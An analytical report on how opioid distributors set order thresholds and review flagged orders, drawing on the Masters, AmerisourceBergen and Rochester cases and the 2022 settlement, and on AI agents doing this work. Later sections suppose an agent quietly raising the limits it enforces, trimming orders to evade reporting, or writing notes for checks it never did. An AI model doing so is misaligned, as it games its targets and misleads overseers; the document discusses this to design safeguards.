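Masters' formula would have flagged the growing pharmacy in its first month and every month after. But it also flags the steady pharmacy too often, because random variation alone puts that pharmacy over the limit on any one drug about one month in seven. If the pharmacy buys ten drugs whose quantities vary independently, the chance that it stays within all ten limits in a given month is (6/7)¹⁰, or about 21%. The formula would therefore flag it in about 79% of months, even though nothing is wrong.

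In practice, orders for different drugs don't vary independently, because a busy month raises demand for many of them at once. This changes how the flags are spread across months, but their average number stays at ten-sevenths, or about 1.4 a month. If orders for all ten drugs always rose and fell together, the pharmacy would exceed all ten limits in one month out of seven and none in the other six.

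How much a customer's purchases vary also doesn't affect how often it exceeds the limit. A pharmacy that buys between 4,950 and 5,050 tablets exceeds the limit as often as one that buys between 2,000 and 8,000, although the first may exceed it by only a few tablets. A better formula would compare the excess with the customer's usual variation.

The calculation leaves out trends, seasons and tied months. It also compares whole calendar months, while Masters' software tested every 30-day period, which gave an order more chances to exceed the limit. The software's separate checks on frequency and timing would have added more holds. None of Masters' customers bought only from Masters, and its owner said this made their purchases harder to predict. A pharmacy might have exceeded a limit only because it had bought less from another wholesaler that month.

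The three-times formula would hardly ever flag the steady pharmacy, but it lets the growing one through.

### Raising the limit

A distributor could also prevent a flag by raising a pharmacy's limit before the order arrived. Keenan found that the distributors often did this when a pharmacy came close to its limit, which let them avoid reporting many orders. AmerisourceBergen "made adjustments" for one pharmacy because opioids were the pharmacy's "primary business", although that is a reason for suspicion. Less than a year later, the DEA blocked the pharmacy from buying opioids.

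An AmerisourceBergen employee emailed pharmacies that were close to their limits so that they could ask for higher ones, and said this was to prevent "a bunch of orders" from being reported to the DEA. McKesson also warned customers who were near their limits. Its witnesses told Faber that the notices gave the company time to review a request before it blocked orders for legitimate prescriptions, and that the customer still had to go through the full procedure.

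McKesson's employees disagreed about how demanding that procedure was. Some testified that they investigated the customer before granting an increase, while others said that increases were "almost automatic" and sometimes happened without a request from the customer. On paper, a director of regulatory affairs had to approve each request, but this requirement did not ensure a serious review.

The design of McKesson's system may have made this worse. Between 2008 and 2013, when an order exceeded a pharmacy's limit, the software blocked the drug for the rest of the month, and staff could not review and release the order. A pharmacy that needed more, even for just one month, had to get its limit raised. In 2013 McKesson tightened its checks and changed limits less often.

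Raising a limit did not explicitly break any DEA rule, as Keenan acknowledges, and could be justified when a pharmacy took on new patients. Increases also did not always lead to larger orders. AmerisourceBergen both raised and lowered the limit for SafeScript, a pharmacy in Huntington, and McCann noted that the pharmacy's oxycodone purchases fell after one increase. In the worst cases, the company was at fault for raising the limit without first learning why the pharmacy wanted more.

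### The rules since 2022

Under the 2022 settlement, *Injunctive Relief* requires the three distributors to use mainly "model-based" thresholds, which come from a statistical model, but the settlement does not prescribe a formula. Distributors must document their reasons when they set a threshold another way. The model must suit the data and account for how likely people are to divert each drug, the customer's own history, and the history of customers in similar regions. Distributors must set a threshold for each new customer before its first delivery.

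The settlement's most useful rule requires a distributor to judge a pharmacy's size partly by how many non-controlled medicines it buys or dispenses. Smaller pharmacies should generally have lower limits. Suppose two pharmacies each order 20,000 opioid tablets a month, but one also sells 400,000 tablets of other medicines and the other only 30,000. The first should have the higher limit. If the second then doubles its opioid orders, it is no larger by this measure, so its size does not justify a higher limit.

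This might not stop the gradual climb in the first example, because the settlement does not specify how heavily the model should weigh past orders. The regional comparison could also mislead, since in a place like Cabell County the neighbours' orders were inflated too. An outside monitor reviews each company's thresholds every year and could notice this, but only if the annual report compares the area with others.

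The settlement is stricter about increases. Before it grants a customer's request for a higher threshold, the distributor must ask for the reason, review three months of dispensing data and visit the pharmacy if necessary. Compliance staff decide without the sales department and must put their reasons in writing. Nobody at the company may tell a customer that it is approaching its threshold, suggest that it ask for an increase or recommend an amount. Staff may still contact a customer to understand its orders. The head of the compliance programme can approve criteria for other adjustments, such as for seasonal demand, emergencies and computer errors.

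An order that exceeds the threshold may not ship, and the distributor must report it. AmerisourceBergen's *U.S. Opioid Settlement Injunctive Relief* (2022), a presentation for customers, warned pharmacies that a new algorithm would flag more lines of their orders. The company would automatically cancel and report those lines and ship the rest. A pharmacy that could not meet its patients' legitimate needs could request a review of its threshold, supported by 90 days of dispensing data. Automatic cancellation removes the old temptation to release a flagged order, but it makes a badly set threshold more damaging, because no employee can correct the threshold before the cancellation.

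### Should customers know their limits?

*Injunctive Relief* also forbids the distributors to tell customers their thresholds or how they calculate them. The document gives no reason, but a good one is that a customer that knows its limit can order just below it every month and buy the rest elsewhere. Rafalski had investigated this kind of buying at Mallinckrodt, the drug manufacturer, whose data showed that some pharmacies or practitioners bought large quantities of the same product through several distributors.

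Secrecy also preserves evidence. Pillard wrote that a pharmacy's attempts to obtain unusual amounts are "powerful evidence" that it is operating illegally. If the distributor warns the pharmacy first, a corrupt owner will order less, and the DEA will never hear of the attempt. The warnings therefore seem worse than an ordinary courtesy to customers, even where the company carefully reviewed every request that followed.

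The main argument against keeping thresholds secret is that secrecy harms honest customers. A pharmacist who doesn't know the limit can't plan around it, and may learn of it when a delivery arrives without a drug that a patient needs. The pharmacist also can't point out that the distributor has used the wrong data, for example by treating a pharmacy that serves a hospice as an ordinary shop. McKesson's reason for its notices was valid, even if the notices also helped customers avoid being reported.

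A customer can also estimate a secret limit from one cancelled order, and the estimate holds at least until the distributor recalculates the limit. If a pharmacy has already received 10,000 tablets this month and the distributor cancels its next order of 500 because of its size, the limit must be between 10,000 and 10,500. The distributor has to report the cancelled order, but the report does the customer little harm if nobody acts on it.

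On balance, a company can reasonably keep the threshold and the exact formula secret as long as it publishes what evidence it accepts for an increase and how quickly it will decide. An honest pharmacy can usually produce dispensing records and an explanation that checks out, and knowing that these are required gives a dishonest one little advantage. The outside monitor should see everything, because keeping the details from customers excludes the people most likely to notice a mistake.

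### Limits that an agent learns

These problems remain when an operator replaces a fixed formula with an AI agent. If the agent learns what is normal from past shipments, its baseline will include diverted orders. The operator can exclude customers it later dropped and orders that staff released without recording a reason, but not diversion it never discovered. It therefore needs to compare orders with data other than its own past shipments of the restricted product. It can use sales of unrestricted goods, as in the settlement, or national data, although the national figures were also inflated during the opioid epidemic.

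The operator must also decide whether cancelled orders count toward a customer's limit. Pillard describes Masters' software as tracking the doses customers ordered. If a system includes orders the company refused, a customer can raise its own limit by repeatedly ordering more than the company will ship. It would be safer to calculate the limit from shipments that passed a proper check and keep the refused orders as evidence of what the customer tried to buy.

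Customers will also look for gaps, and a customer with its own purchasing agent can do so with little effort. It might divide an order among several days, product strengths or accounts. A limit on the total for a whole drug family handles the first two, but if the limit is 10,000 tablets per calendar month, a customer can buy 10,000 on 31 January and 10,000 more on 1 February. Masters prevented this by counting orders over any 30-day period. To catch orders divided among accounts, the agent that flags orders needs records of which accounts have the same owner, and it can't detect purchases from other sellers without shared data. The settlement provides for a clearinghouse that would combine the distributors' records for this purpose.

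Customers could also learn the limit from an agent that talks to them, either by asking it directly or by trying many versions of the same order and comparing its replies. Telling the agent to keep the number secret may not be enough. The operator could keep the limit in a separate program that returns only a decision, so the agent never has the number to disclose.

### Changes that need a person's approval

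The most serious danger is an agent that can change the limits it is supposed to enforce. If its operator judges it by how many orders it completes, or how few it holds, raising a limit is the easiest way to improve its results. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone. It might reasonably conclude that a regular customer has outgrown an old limit, then conclude the same thing the next month. An agent that can edit orders creates a similar problem, because it could cut an order to fit under the limit. Masters' employees did this, and the DEA never learned what the pharmacies had asked for.

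A person should therefore approve any increase in a limit beyond what the approved formula produces, mainly because nobody is likely to complain about a mistaken increase, whereas a customer would complain about a limit that is too low. The agent could lower a limit on its own in an urgent case, but it would have to tell a person the same day because the change may leave a legitimate customer without supplies.

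Changes to the formula, including the multiplier, the length of history and the way the system groups drugs or customers, also need approval because one change can affect every customer at once. The agent needs approval to move a customer into a larger size group or record a new kind of business. The settlement requires distributors to verify a customer's claim about its business model, where practicable, before using it to set a limit. For predictable events such as seasonal demand, a person can approve the criteria in advance and let the agent apply them for a fixed period.

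Routine recalculation is harder to control. A distributor with 16,000 pharmacies and ten limited drugs would have 160,000 limits to update each month, too many for people to review properly. But in the first example, the formula alone raised the limit from 3,000 to about 156,000. A cap on the total automatic increase would deal with this. If a limit could rise by at most 25% in a year without approval, a person would be alerted to the pharmacy growing by 50% a month in the third month, and to the one growing by 10% a month in the fifth. The right cap depends on how fast honest customers grow, which the operator would have to measure.

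The person who approves an increase in a customer's limit should see the limit from a year earlier, the customer's explanation and the records that support it. McKesson's experience suggests that the operator should also track how often approvers refuse. Before deployment, the operator can test the whole system with a simulated customer whose orders grow steadily, and check that someone receives a request for approval.

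## Alert fatigue and superficial review of flagged orders

A threshold only selects orders for someone to examine, and the most common failure in the record came after that step. Between 2007 and 2011, AmerisourceBergen logged 775 over-limit orders from one Cabell County pharmacy. According to Keenan, the company reported 16 of them to the DEA, or about 2%. Cardinal reported a handful of orders a year from all its customers. McKesson reported almost none in 2008 and 2009, and more after the DEA reprimanded it.

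These figures alone don't prove that the reviews were bad. A pharmacy that passes its monthly limit early may exceed it with every later order that month, so the 775 orders may come from far fewer episodes. Reviewers may also have had good reasons to clear some of them. Faber, the trial judge, found that the three distributors blocked every suspicious order they identified.

But he relied mainly on testimony from the companies' own employees, and the finding is less reassuring than it sounds. Once a reviewer clears an order, the company no longer counts it as suspicious, so a company could clear 759 orders without reading them and still truthfully say that it had blocked every suspicious order it identified. The best evidence of what reviewers did comes from Masters' files.

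### What Masters' staff did with held orders

Pillard writes that hundreds of times Masters neither reported a held order nor did the investigation its own procedure required. Sometimes employees deleted the order, or reduced it to fit under the limit and shipped the reduced amount. In May 2010, for example, they cut a Tru-Valu order for 12,000 oxycodone tablets to 7,200. According to a witness statement that the DEA quotes, staff at first deleted orders over the limit and told customers when they could order again, but later reduced the orders instead.

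Employees released many other held orders unchanged, with no record that anyone had called the pharmacy. Some of the reasons they noted were plainly false. They wrote that an order matched the pharmacy's dispensing report when no current report was on file, or that an order was within the limit when the software had held it for exceeding it.

When employees did call, they tended to accept plausible explanations that a few more questions would have tested. City View said it needed large amounts of oxycodone because it served two small nursing homes and was near a medical centre. Nobody recorded the homes' names or asked how many residents they had. Superior Pharmacy said it supplied a residential facility for juveniles, but Masters did not find out how many patients lived there or whether they would be treated with strong oxycodone tablets. Medical Plaza said it was in a building with 60 doctors,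 and Masters did not ask what kind of medicine they practised.

An unchecked explanation could also affect later reviews. In February 2010, Tru-Valu ordered 46,800 oxycodone tablets against a limit of 25,000. Its pharmacist said that a local supermarket had closed and that he was getting some of its business. Masters did not verify this, and used the same explanation in March to justify shipping 55,200. In April the software apparently held the pharmacy's orders again, this time because of their timing. Staff released 48,000 tablets because the total was below March's. By then Masters had shipped 150,000 tablets in three months without verifying the pharmacist's explanation.

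Employees often noted that they were releasing an order "with reservation". They had read enough to have doubts, which by the DEA's standard was a reason to report the order. In September 2010, someone at Masters wrote that Tru-Valu should receive no more oxycodone until the company had addressed its reservations. The next day, staff asked the pharmacist whether he had many out-of-state customers, and Masters shipped another 13,200 tablets.

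Gail Randall, the administrative law judge, credited Masters with hundreds of reports. The DEA agreed with Masters that she had overestimated how many orders the software put on hold, so the number of failures is uncertain, but the individual examples are well documented.

### Why a missing record counted as evidence

Masters argued that its employees had investigated the held orders even where the files contained no record of it. Randall largely accepted this. She reasoned that neither DEA rules nor company policy required staff to write down why they released an order, so a missing note was not substantial evidence that nobody had called. Eric Schulze, a former compliance employee, had testified that he would "not necessarily" document every phone call.

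The DEA reached the opposite conclusion by applying an old rule of evidence. If a business would naturally have recorded an event, the absence of a record is evidence that the event did not happen. Masters had told DEA inspectors in 2009 that it kept permanent records of all held orders and what became of them. Its consultant Wayne Corona, a former vice-president, called documentation the "linchpin" of the system. Schulze also agreed that staff should record significant contact with a customer.

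The DEA's most persuasive point was that employees usually did note a reason for releasing an order, but the reason had nothing to do with anything a pharmacist might have said on the phone. It is hard to see why someone who had just been given a good explanation would write down something else.

A busy employee may forget to note one call, but several missing notes are stronger evidence that the calls were never made. If staff forgot to note one call in five, and each lapse was independent, the chance that five calls in a row would go unrecorded is about one in 3,000. The evidence would be much weaker at a company that had never promised to keep such records.

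### Fatigue, understaffing, indifference and evasion

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention that follows when most of the alerts a reviewer sees are false. It is a natural explanation for careless reviews, but there are others. Reviewers may have too little time for the number of orders, they may not care, or they may deliberately keep flags from leading to reports. A company that misidentifies the cause will probably choose the wrong remedy. For example, reducing the number of alerts won't help if staff are avoiding reports.

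The evidence for understaffing is strongest at AmerisourceBergen, although it consists of allegations. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's civil complaint, *United States of America v. AmerisourceBergen Corporation* (2022), the company had only about five or six dedicated reviewers for much of the period after 2014. One of them reviewed about 43,200 orders in a year, often 240 in a day, and spent less than half his working time on it. He admitted that he frequently took about 45 seconds to decide not to report an order. Reviewing 240 orders at that speed takes three hours, but spending 20 minutes on each would take 80 hours, so he could not have investigated them all properly in a day however hard he concentrated.

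The complaint also alleges that reviewers lacked basic information. The company often had no completed customer form, although its policy required each review to begin with one. Reviewers generally could not see what other AmerisourceBergen subsidiaries sold to the same customer. Until late 2017, warehouse employees with minimal training could clear flagged orders of drugs the company classed as low or medium risk, including fentanyl. The company replied that the government had "cherry picked" possible violations, according to WUSF's *Feds sue AmerisourceBergen over 'hundreds of thousands' of alleged opioid violations* (2022).

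Fatigue is plausible in these conditions, and staff told the company's consultants they felt "overwhelmed", but other figures in the complaint suggest it was not the whole explanation. Under the old monitoring system, AmerisourceBergen filed more than 35,000 reports in 2014. A new system then flagged a smaller share of orders, only 0.29% in 2017, and the flagged orders were more extreme. If false alerts had been the main problem, reviewers should have taken the remaining flags more seriously. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the company instead filed fewer than 350 reports in 2017 and left well over 99% of flagged orders unreported. The comparison is imperfect because staffing and policies also changed.

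The record at Masters supports evasion better than fatigue. A tired reviewer would probably click "release". Reducing an order to just under the limit takes more effort, because the employee must notice the excess and work out how much to remove. The witness who described these edits also explained their purpose: "We were looking at orders to determine what we could justify shipping out."

Whether the employees meant to keep information from the DEA is disputed. Jennifer Seiple, the head of compliance, said Masters never edited orders to bring customers within their limits. Schulze called this "simply not true". Corona accepted that the practice was common and subverted the duty to report, but said this was not the intention. Randall believed staff had business reasons. The DEA considered intent irrelevant because the regulation requires the report regardless. Corona's account may well be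 true of some employees, who could have believed that a smaller shipment solved the problem.

Some evidence also suggests indifference. Masters' inspector sometimes noted that a pharmacy dispensed a high share of controlled drugs and recommended obtaining a new dispensing report, but the compliance department did not follow these recommendations. Seiple explained that company policy did not specify what percentage counted as "high". The DEA concluded that Masters seemed to ask about percentages only to create the "illusion" of due diligence. Understaffing may have contributed here too, but it does not explain why Masters kept asking about percentages without deciding which ones would be cause for concern.

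### Why most flags are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a distributor receives 10,000 orders, of which 100 will be diverted. Its software flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 orders.

| | Diverted | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
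| All orders | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, are correct. Reviewing all of them takes one person 195 hours at 20 minutes per flag, or nearly five weeks of full-time work, but just over seven hours at 45 seconds per flag. If only 0.1% of orders were diverted, the same software would raise about 509 flags, and only nine would be correct.

A reviewer who releases every flagged order will therefore be right 85% of the time, and nobody is likely to point out the mistakes. This experience makes the flags seem unimportant, even though the software is working as designed.

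But the reviewer would be wrong to treat a 15% chance of diversion as negligible, because even a 10% chance is grounds for a report unless an investigation clears the order.

### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals have measured this problem for years, because their software warns doctors about possible drug interactions, allergies and unsuitable doses, and doctors can usually override the warnings. According to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, Phansalkar and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. One large medical centre's system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, leaving about four per admission that mattered.

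*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that false alerts can also lead doctors to override alerts automatically and miss the ones that could prevent harm. Some evidence suggests that the number of alerts matters. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study by Slight and colleagues in which nurses in British hospitals who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on nurses' self-reports and looked at one point in time, so it can't establish that the number of alerts caused these differences.

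But a high override rate doesn't prove fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that staff may override an alert because it is a duplicate, they know of an exception, or they have made a justified clinical decision. The same caution applies to AmerisourceBergen's 775 orders.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* used hospital data to examine 2,361 warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them process some of these drugs slowly. Doctors overrode 882 of the warnings, or 37%. The rate stayed between 34% and 40% each year from 2020 to 2024, with no sign that doctors were gradually losing interest.

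When the patient had taken such a painkiller before, doctors overrode 845 of 1,412 warnings (60%), compared with 37 of 949 (about 4%) in the other cases. They seem to have considered the patient's history rather than ignored the alerts, perhaps reasoning that the patient had already tolerated the drug, though that reasoning could be wrong. The override rate also ranged from 4% in emergency medicine to 57% in rheumatology, so a single hospital-wide average would have hidden large differences between specialties.

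Asking staff for a reason when they override an alert is a limited safeguard. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied a warning about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Users overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, choosing a reason from a list each time. In 650 of those cases, the reason was a plan to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient later. These plans may have been sensible, but they help the patient only if someone carries them out. Masters' releases "with reservation" had the same weakness.

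The hospital figures show that people routinely dismiss most of the alerts they see, even when the harm would fall on someone in front of them. We can't use these figures to estimate how often drug distributors' staff suffered from alert fatigue, because a doctor who overrides a warning has the patient's records and is responsible for the patient's treatment, while a distributor's reviewer has neither the records nor that responsibility.

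### What changes when an AI agent reviews the flags

An AI agent does not get bored, and its operator can run as many copies as the operator can pay for. For each of the 585 flags, an agent could check whether the latest dispensing report was missing and, if so, request a new one. Using agents this way would remove most of the limit on staff labour that the AmerisourceBergen complaint describes.

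The agent would not change the base rate, since 495 of the 585 flagged orders would still be legitimate. Suppose it correctly clears 80% of these but also wrongly clears 10% of the diverted orders. It would release 405 orders, nine of them diverted, and escalate 180, nearly half of them (81) diverted. People could review the escalated orders in 60 hours, instead of spending 195 hours on all 585. But no person would examine the nine diverted orders the agent released, or the ten the software never flagged.

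The operator could use some of the saved time to review flags from a more sensitive detector. If the software caught 98 of the 100 diverted orders but flagged 20% of the legitimate ones, it would raise 2,078 flags, which would take people 693 hours to review. An agent with the same error rates as before would escalate about 484 of them, including 88 diverted orders, and people could review those in about 161 hours. This would take less time than the original system and catch more diverted orders than the agent did with the original detector. The error rates are invented, so an operator would have to measure its own before relying on this argument.

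Having a person approve every release the agent recommends may not make the process much safer. In the first example, only nine of the 405 recommendations are wrong, so someone who approved all of them without looking would be right 98% of the time. The approver would have even less reason to pay attention than a reviewer of the original flags, and the company would have a record of human approval for each wrong release. It would be better to give the approver fewer cases and enough time to investigate them.

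### Plausible stories

The agent could also repeat Masters' mistake of accepting whatever the customer said. An explanation is evidence only if honest customers are more likely to give it than dishonest ones. Suppose 95% of the legitimate customers behind the 585 flags can give a plausible reason for their order, and so can 90% of the dishonest ones. Before anyone asks, the chance of diversion is 15.4%. After a plausible answer, it is

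81 / (81 + 470) ≈ 14.7%.

The conversation has taught the reviewer almost nothing. Now suppose the reviewer checks the story with an independent source, for example by calling the nursing homes, and that 90% of legitimate customers pass the check but only 10% of dishonest ones do. For a customer who passes, the chance of diversion falls to

9 / (9 + 445.5) ≈ 2.0%.

So most of the value lies in verification. A language model may be particularly exposed to this problem because it works with text, and a dishonest customer can easily supply detailed, consistent text, or have another language model write it. The customer can reuse a story that works, and other copies of the same agent will probably accept it too. The wrongly cleared orders would then not be a random 10%, and the error rate could rise over time even if the agent stayed the same.

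Training an agent on past decisions could make the problem worse. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* lists proposed remedies for alert fatigue, including machine-learning systems that learn how individual prescribers respond to alerts and suppress some alerts. Such a system can't easily tell a justified override from a careless one. If the government's description of AmerisourceBergen's reviewers in 2017 is accurate, an agent trained on their decisions could have matched them more than 99% of the time by never recommending a report.

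The operator also needs to check the agent's written reasons. At Masters, a missing note suggested that nobody had made the call. An agent can write a note for every order even if it skipped the checks, so a complete file is much weaker evidence that the checks were done. The operator needs a separate, automatic log of which documents the agent opened, whom it contacted and what responses it received. If the agent writes that an order matches the current dispensing report, the operator should be able to confirm in the log that the agent opened that report.

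### Better alerts and better reviews

The most direct remedy for alert fatigue is to remove useless alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives hospital examples, such as a warning that appears because a doctor opened a form before the pharmacist had finished with it. After the medical centre with 48 alerts per admission redesigned its system, the number fell by 75% and staff accepted the alerts more readily.

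An operator can reduce alerts by ignoring real signs of diversion. AmerisourceBergen's new system used three thresholds and, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, flagged an order only if it exceeded at least two. An order that was unusual only in size could ship without review, although the regulation treats unusual size alone as suspicious. Before removing a type of alert, the operator should have someone investigate a sample of the orders that alert flagged. A low reporting rate is not enough to justify removal, since careless reviewers also report few orders.

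Ranking puts the most worrying flags first, so that reviewers see them while they have time. It should be based on the customer as well as the order. The 775 orders from one pharmacy raised largely the same question, and one thorough investigation of that pharmacy would have been more useful than hundreds of quick reviews. This idea has some indirect support from Hogue and colleagues' hospital model, which agreed with pharmacists better on whole profiles than on single orders. Even after an investigation, however, the distributor's duty still applies to each later order.

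The operator should also require evidence before a flagged order is released. AmerisourceBergen's reviewers had to choose a reason code from a menu, but this did not prevent the superficial reviews the complaint describes. A stronger system would block a flagged order until the file contained a current dispensing report, the customer's explanation and confirmation from someone other than the customer. It would have no option to release "with reservation", and neither staff nor agents could delete or overwrite the original order. These rules counter indifference and evasion as well as fatigue, although people can still attach the wrong document.

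Audits of released orders show whether the rules are working. If an auditor randomly picks 50 of the 405 orders the agent released, the sample has about a 70% chance of including at least one of the nine diverted orders. The auditor must then investigate thoroughly enough to recognise it, so it makes sense to spend hours rather than minutes on each order. Auditors should also check how long reviewers take and whether some release far more orders than others. AmerisourceBergen could have found the 45-second reviews in its own records.

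An operator can measure failures that audits may miss by mixing fictional orders with known problems into the real ones and counting how many the reviewer or agent releases. Some of these test orders should come with a believable story that fails when checked, such as a nursing home that does not exist. The operator needs many tests, because an agent that passes 20 in a row could still have a true failure rate of nearly 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and it takes about 60 passes in a row to bring that below 5%. The operator also needs a control outside the agent that stops the test orders before they reach the warehouse or the DEA, and should vary the orders so that the agent can't learn to recognise them.

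## Sales pressure on the people and systems that flag orders

A distributor earns money by filling the same orders that it may have to refuse and report. Refusing one order can cost it more than that sale, because a pharmacy that can't get opioids from one distributor may take the rest of its business elsewhere. A correct refusal mostly benefits people the distributor will never meet, and any penalty for a wrong shipment comes years later. This conflict of interest always pushes towards shipping, though it doesn't corrupt every decision.

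### Rochester Drug Cooperative

The clearest account of this pressure is Rochester Drug Cooperative's own admission, in a statement of facts it agreed to with U.S. Department of Justice prosecutors when it settled criminal charges in 2019. The New York State wholesaler was one of the ten largest distributors in the country, with more than 1,300 pharmacy customers.

Between 2012 and 2016, Rochester filled more than 1.5 million orders for controlled drugs. Its software held about 8,300 orders because they exceeded the customer's monthly limit. The company filled nearly all of these without finding out whether the customer had a legitimate reason for the increase. It reported four orders to the DEA over those years and admitted that it should have reported at least 2,000.

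Rochester's compliance staff had already found red flags at more than 100 customers, so better detection would not have solved the problem. The largest of these customers, a pharmacy in Woodbury, New York, went from about 70,000 units of oxycodone a month to over 200,000 within a year, although Rochester's compliance chief thought it should get no more than 80,000. The company kept supplying the pharmacy with oxycodone and fentanyl until about June 2017.

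Rochester's ownership made the conflict worse. The company belonged to about 310 shareholders, including its largest customers, and paid them yearly dividends based on how much they bought. In fiscal 2015 the Woodbury pharmacy received about $10.6 million of the $31.1 million in dividends. Some board members also owned pharmacies that Rochester supplied. The compliance chief released held orders for board members' pharmacies and large customers in the evening or at weekends, even after staff had marked the orders suspicious.

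The chief executive, Laurence Doud, also had a financial stake. From 2014, his bonus was about 2.5% of the company's adjusted net earnings plus 1% of its net cash flow. His total pay rose from about $660,000 in 2012 to $1.53 million in 2015, while the company's yearly oxycodone sales rose from 4.7 million tablets to 44.3 million. Opioids explain only part of the increase in his pay, since controlled drugs made up about 15% of revenue. The government estimated that he earned $500,000 in bonuses from opioid sales in the five years before he was due to retire, according to Fortune (2023).

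### What executives told compliance staff

The statement of facts quotes many of Doud's emails, although he was not a party to it. Most of them read like ordinary complaints about costs and delays. In March 2015 he wrote that there was "NO return" on compliance work, and in July that the compliance department would get no more staff. He refused to hire as many people as the compliance chief requested and outside consultants recommended. In 2012 the whole department had consisted of an administrative assistant and the compliance chief, who had no earlier experience in compliance. The understaffing that contributed to Rochester's bad reviews was partly a result of the pressure to sell.

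In early 2015 Rochester adopted a written policy that required staff to check a pharmacy's dispensing data before selling it controlled drugs. When sales representatives complained that this took too long, Doud wrote: "Do the compliance after opening. And close it if it looks funny." The company began opening accounts this way without changing the written policy or telling the DEA. Some of the new customers had already lost their accounts with other wholesalers, and one of Rochester's field auditors wrote that the company was "picking up rejects".

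Doud also wanted Rochester to be "the knight in shining armor" for independent pharmacies. The compliance chief turned this into a rule for his staff, "we do not turn in a store", and told them to educate customers instead. Rochester trained them to mark held orders "not suspicious" and to note that "dispensing data supports" the increase without reading the current data. Employees at Masters, by contrast, might have written such false notes out of carelessness or to please customers.

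Several employees objected, but none of them could stop a shipment. One told colleagues she couldn't tell them to hold an order if the compliance chief said to release it.

After prosecutors began demanding documents in 2017, Rochester reported hundreds of suspicious orders from customers it had supplied for years, and it filed at least 400 reports in each year that followed. It had also revised its policy and replaced its head of compliance, and fear may have led it to report too much. Still, the jump from four reports in five years suggests that Rochester had largely chosen not to report suspicious orders before.

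### The prosecutions

In April 2019 prosecutors charged Rochester, Doud and the former compliance chief, William Pietruszewski, with unlawfully distributing oxycodone and fentanyl and conspiring to defraud the DEA. According to the DEA (2019), these were the first felony charges of this kind against a distributor and its executives. Rochester accepted a five-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors postpone a case and drop it if the company keeps its promises. It also paid $20 million and accepted an independent monitor, according to Lincoln Daily News (*New York drug distributor exits opioids after admitting role in crisis*). A consent decree with the U.S. Department of Justice (2019) required it to run a proper programme for identifying and reporting suspicious orders.

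In January 2020 Rochester stopped selling controlled drugs, saying that the legal and compliance costs were "simply not sustainable". It filed for bankruptcy later that year, according to WXXI News' *Former Rochester Drug Cooperative CEO Laurence Doud convicted on conspiracy charges* (2022). Checking orders properly may cost a distributor of this size more than it earns from opioids, at least when the distributor is already in legal trouble.

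A jury convicted Doud of both conspiracies in February 2022 after a two-week trial. In March 2023 Judge George Daniels sentenced him to 27 months in prison and a $100,000 fine. Prosecutors had asked for 180 months, Courthouse News reports, but Daniels had thrown out the jury's finding that the conspiracy involved at least 400 grams of fentanyl. Doud's lawyer planned to base an appeal on a 2022 Supreme Court decision about the criminal intent prosecutors must prove against doctors accused of running pill mills. By July 2023 Doud had withdrawn the appeal and begun his sentence, according to Mealey's *Wholesale Opioid Exec Ends Appeal Of Criminal Conviction, Begins Prison Sentence* (2023), so no appeals court ruled in his case on how that decision applies to a distributor's executives.

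### How the 2022 settlement separates sales from compliance

The settlement between US states and the three largest distributors does not cover Rochester, but many of its rules address problems that arose there. *Injunctive Relief* bars the sales department from setting thresholds, taking part in any decision about them, or interfering with other compliance decisions. What happened at Rochester shows where these rules might still fail.

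| Problem at Rochester | Rule in the settlement | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive's bonus rose with company earnings | Commissioned sales staff may not have targets for controlled drugs, and staff paid partly on customer sales may not lose pay when compliance staff cut off a customer | Pay may still depend on total sales, including controlled drugs |
| The compliance chief reported to the chief executive and chief operating officer | The compliance chief reports to the top lawyer or the head of US drug distribution, and sales staff have no say over compliance staff's pay or jobs | The head of distribution may also be responsible for revenue |
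| The chief executive refused to hire enough staff | A committee of senior executives reviews staffing every year and reports to the board every quarter | Executives who manage sales among other duties may sit on the committee |
| Compliance staff objected without effect | Employees can use an anonymous hotline, and a board committee can order audits | The board itself must be independent of customers |

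The rules are looser for senior executives than for ordinary sales staff, which is a serious weakness because at Rochester the pressure came from the chief executive, Doud. They would apparently still allow a bonus like his, tied to the whole company's earnings. The board committee is the best protection against such a chief executive, since it can review the compliance chief's appointment, pay and replacement. It would have been less useful at Rochester, where some board members owned pharmacies that benefited from the released orders.

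The outside monitor audits each company for five years. It samples the files on new customers, threshold increases, terminated accounts and over-limit orders that shipped anyway, and it reviews how the company pays its sales staff. The distributors pay for this work, up to a combined $3 million in a normal year. Each company can respond to a draft of the audit report before the final version goes to the company and a committee of state attorneys general's offices. The monitor should normally include the company's compliance chief or lawyer when it raises a compliance concern with that committee. These arrangements give the companies some influence, but they can dismiss the monitor only if the states agree or an arbitration panel finds good cause.

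None of the monitor's audit reports appears to be public. The settlement doesn't require anyone to publish them, and the monitor must keep confidential any material that a company marks that way. Outsiders therefore can't yet judge whether separating sales from compliance has led to better decisions. Most of the rules apply for ten years, but the monitor's term lasts only five.

### Agents under performance targets

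An AI agent has no salary or bonus, but its operator may tell it to meet a sales or delivery target, and its developer may have trained it to finish whatever it starts. If the agent must also flag suspicious orders, each flag makes the target harder to meet. Two sets of experiments on simulated office work provide evidence on whether this affects an agent's decisions.

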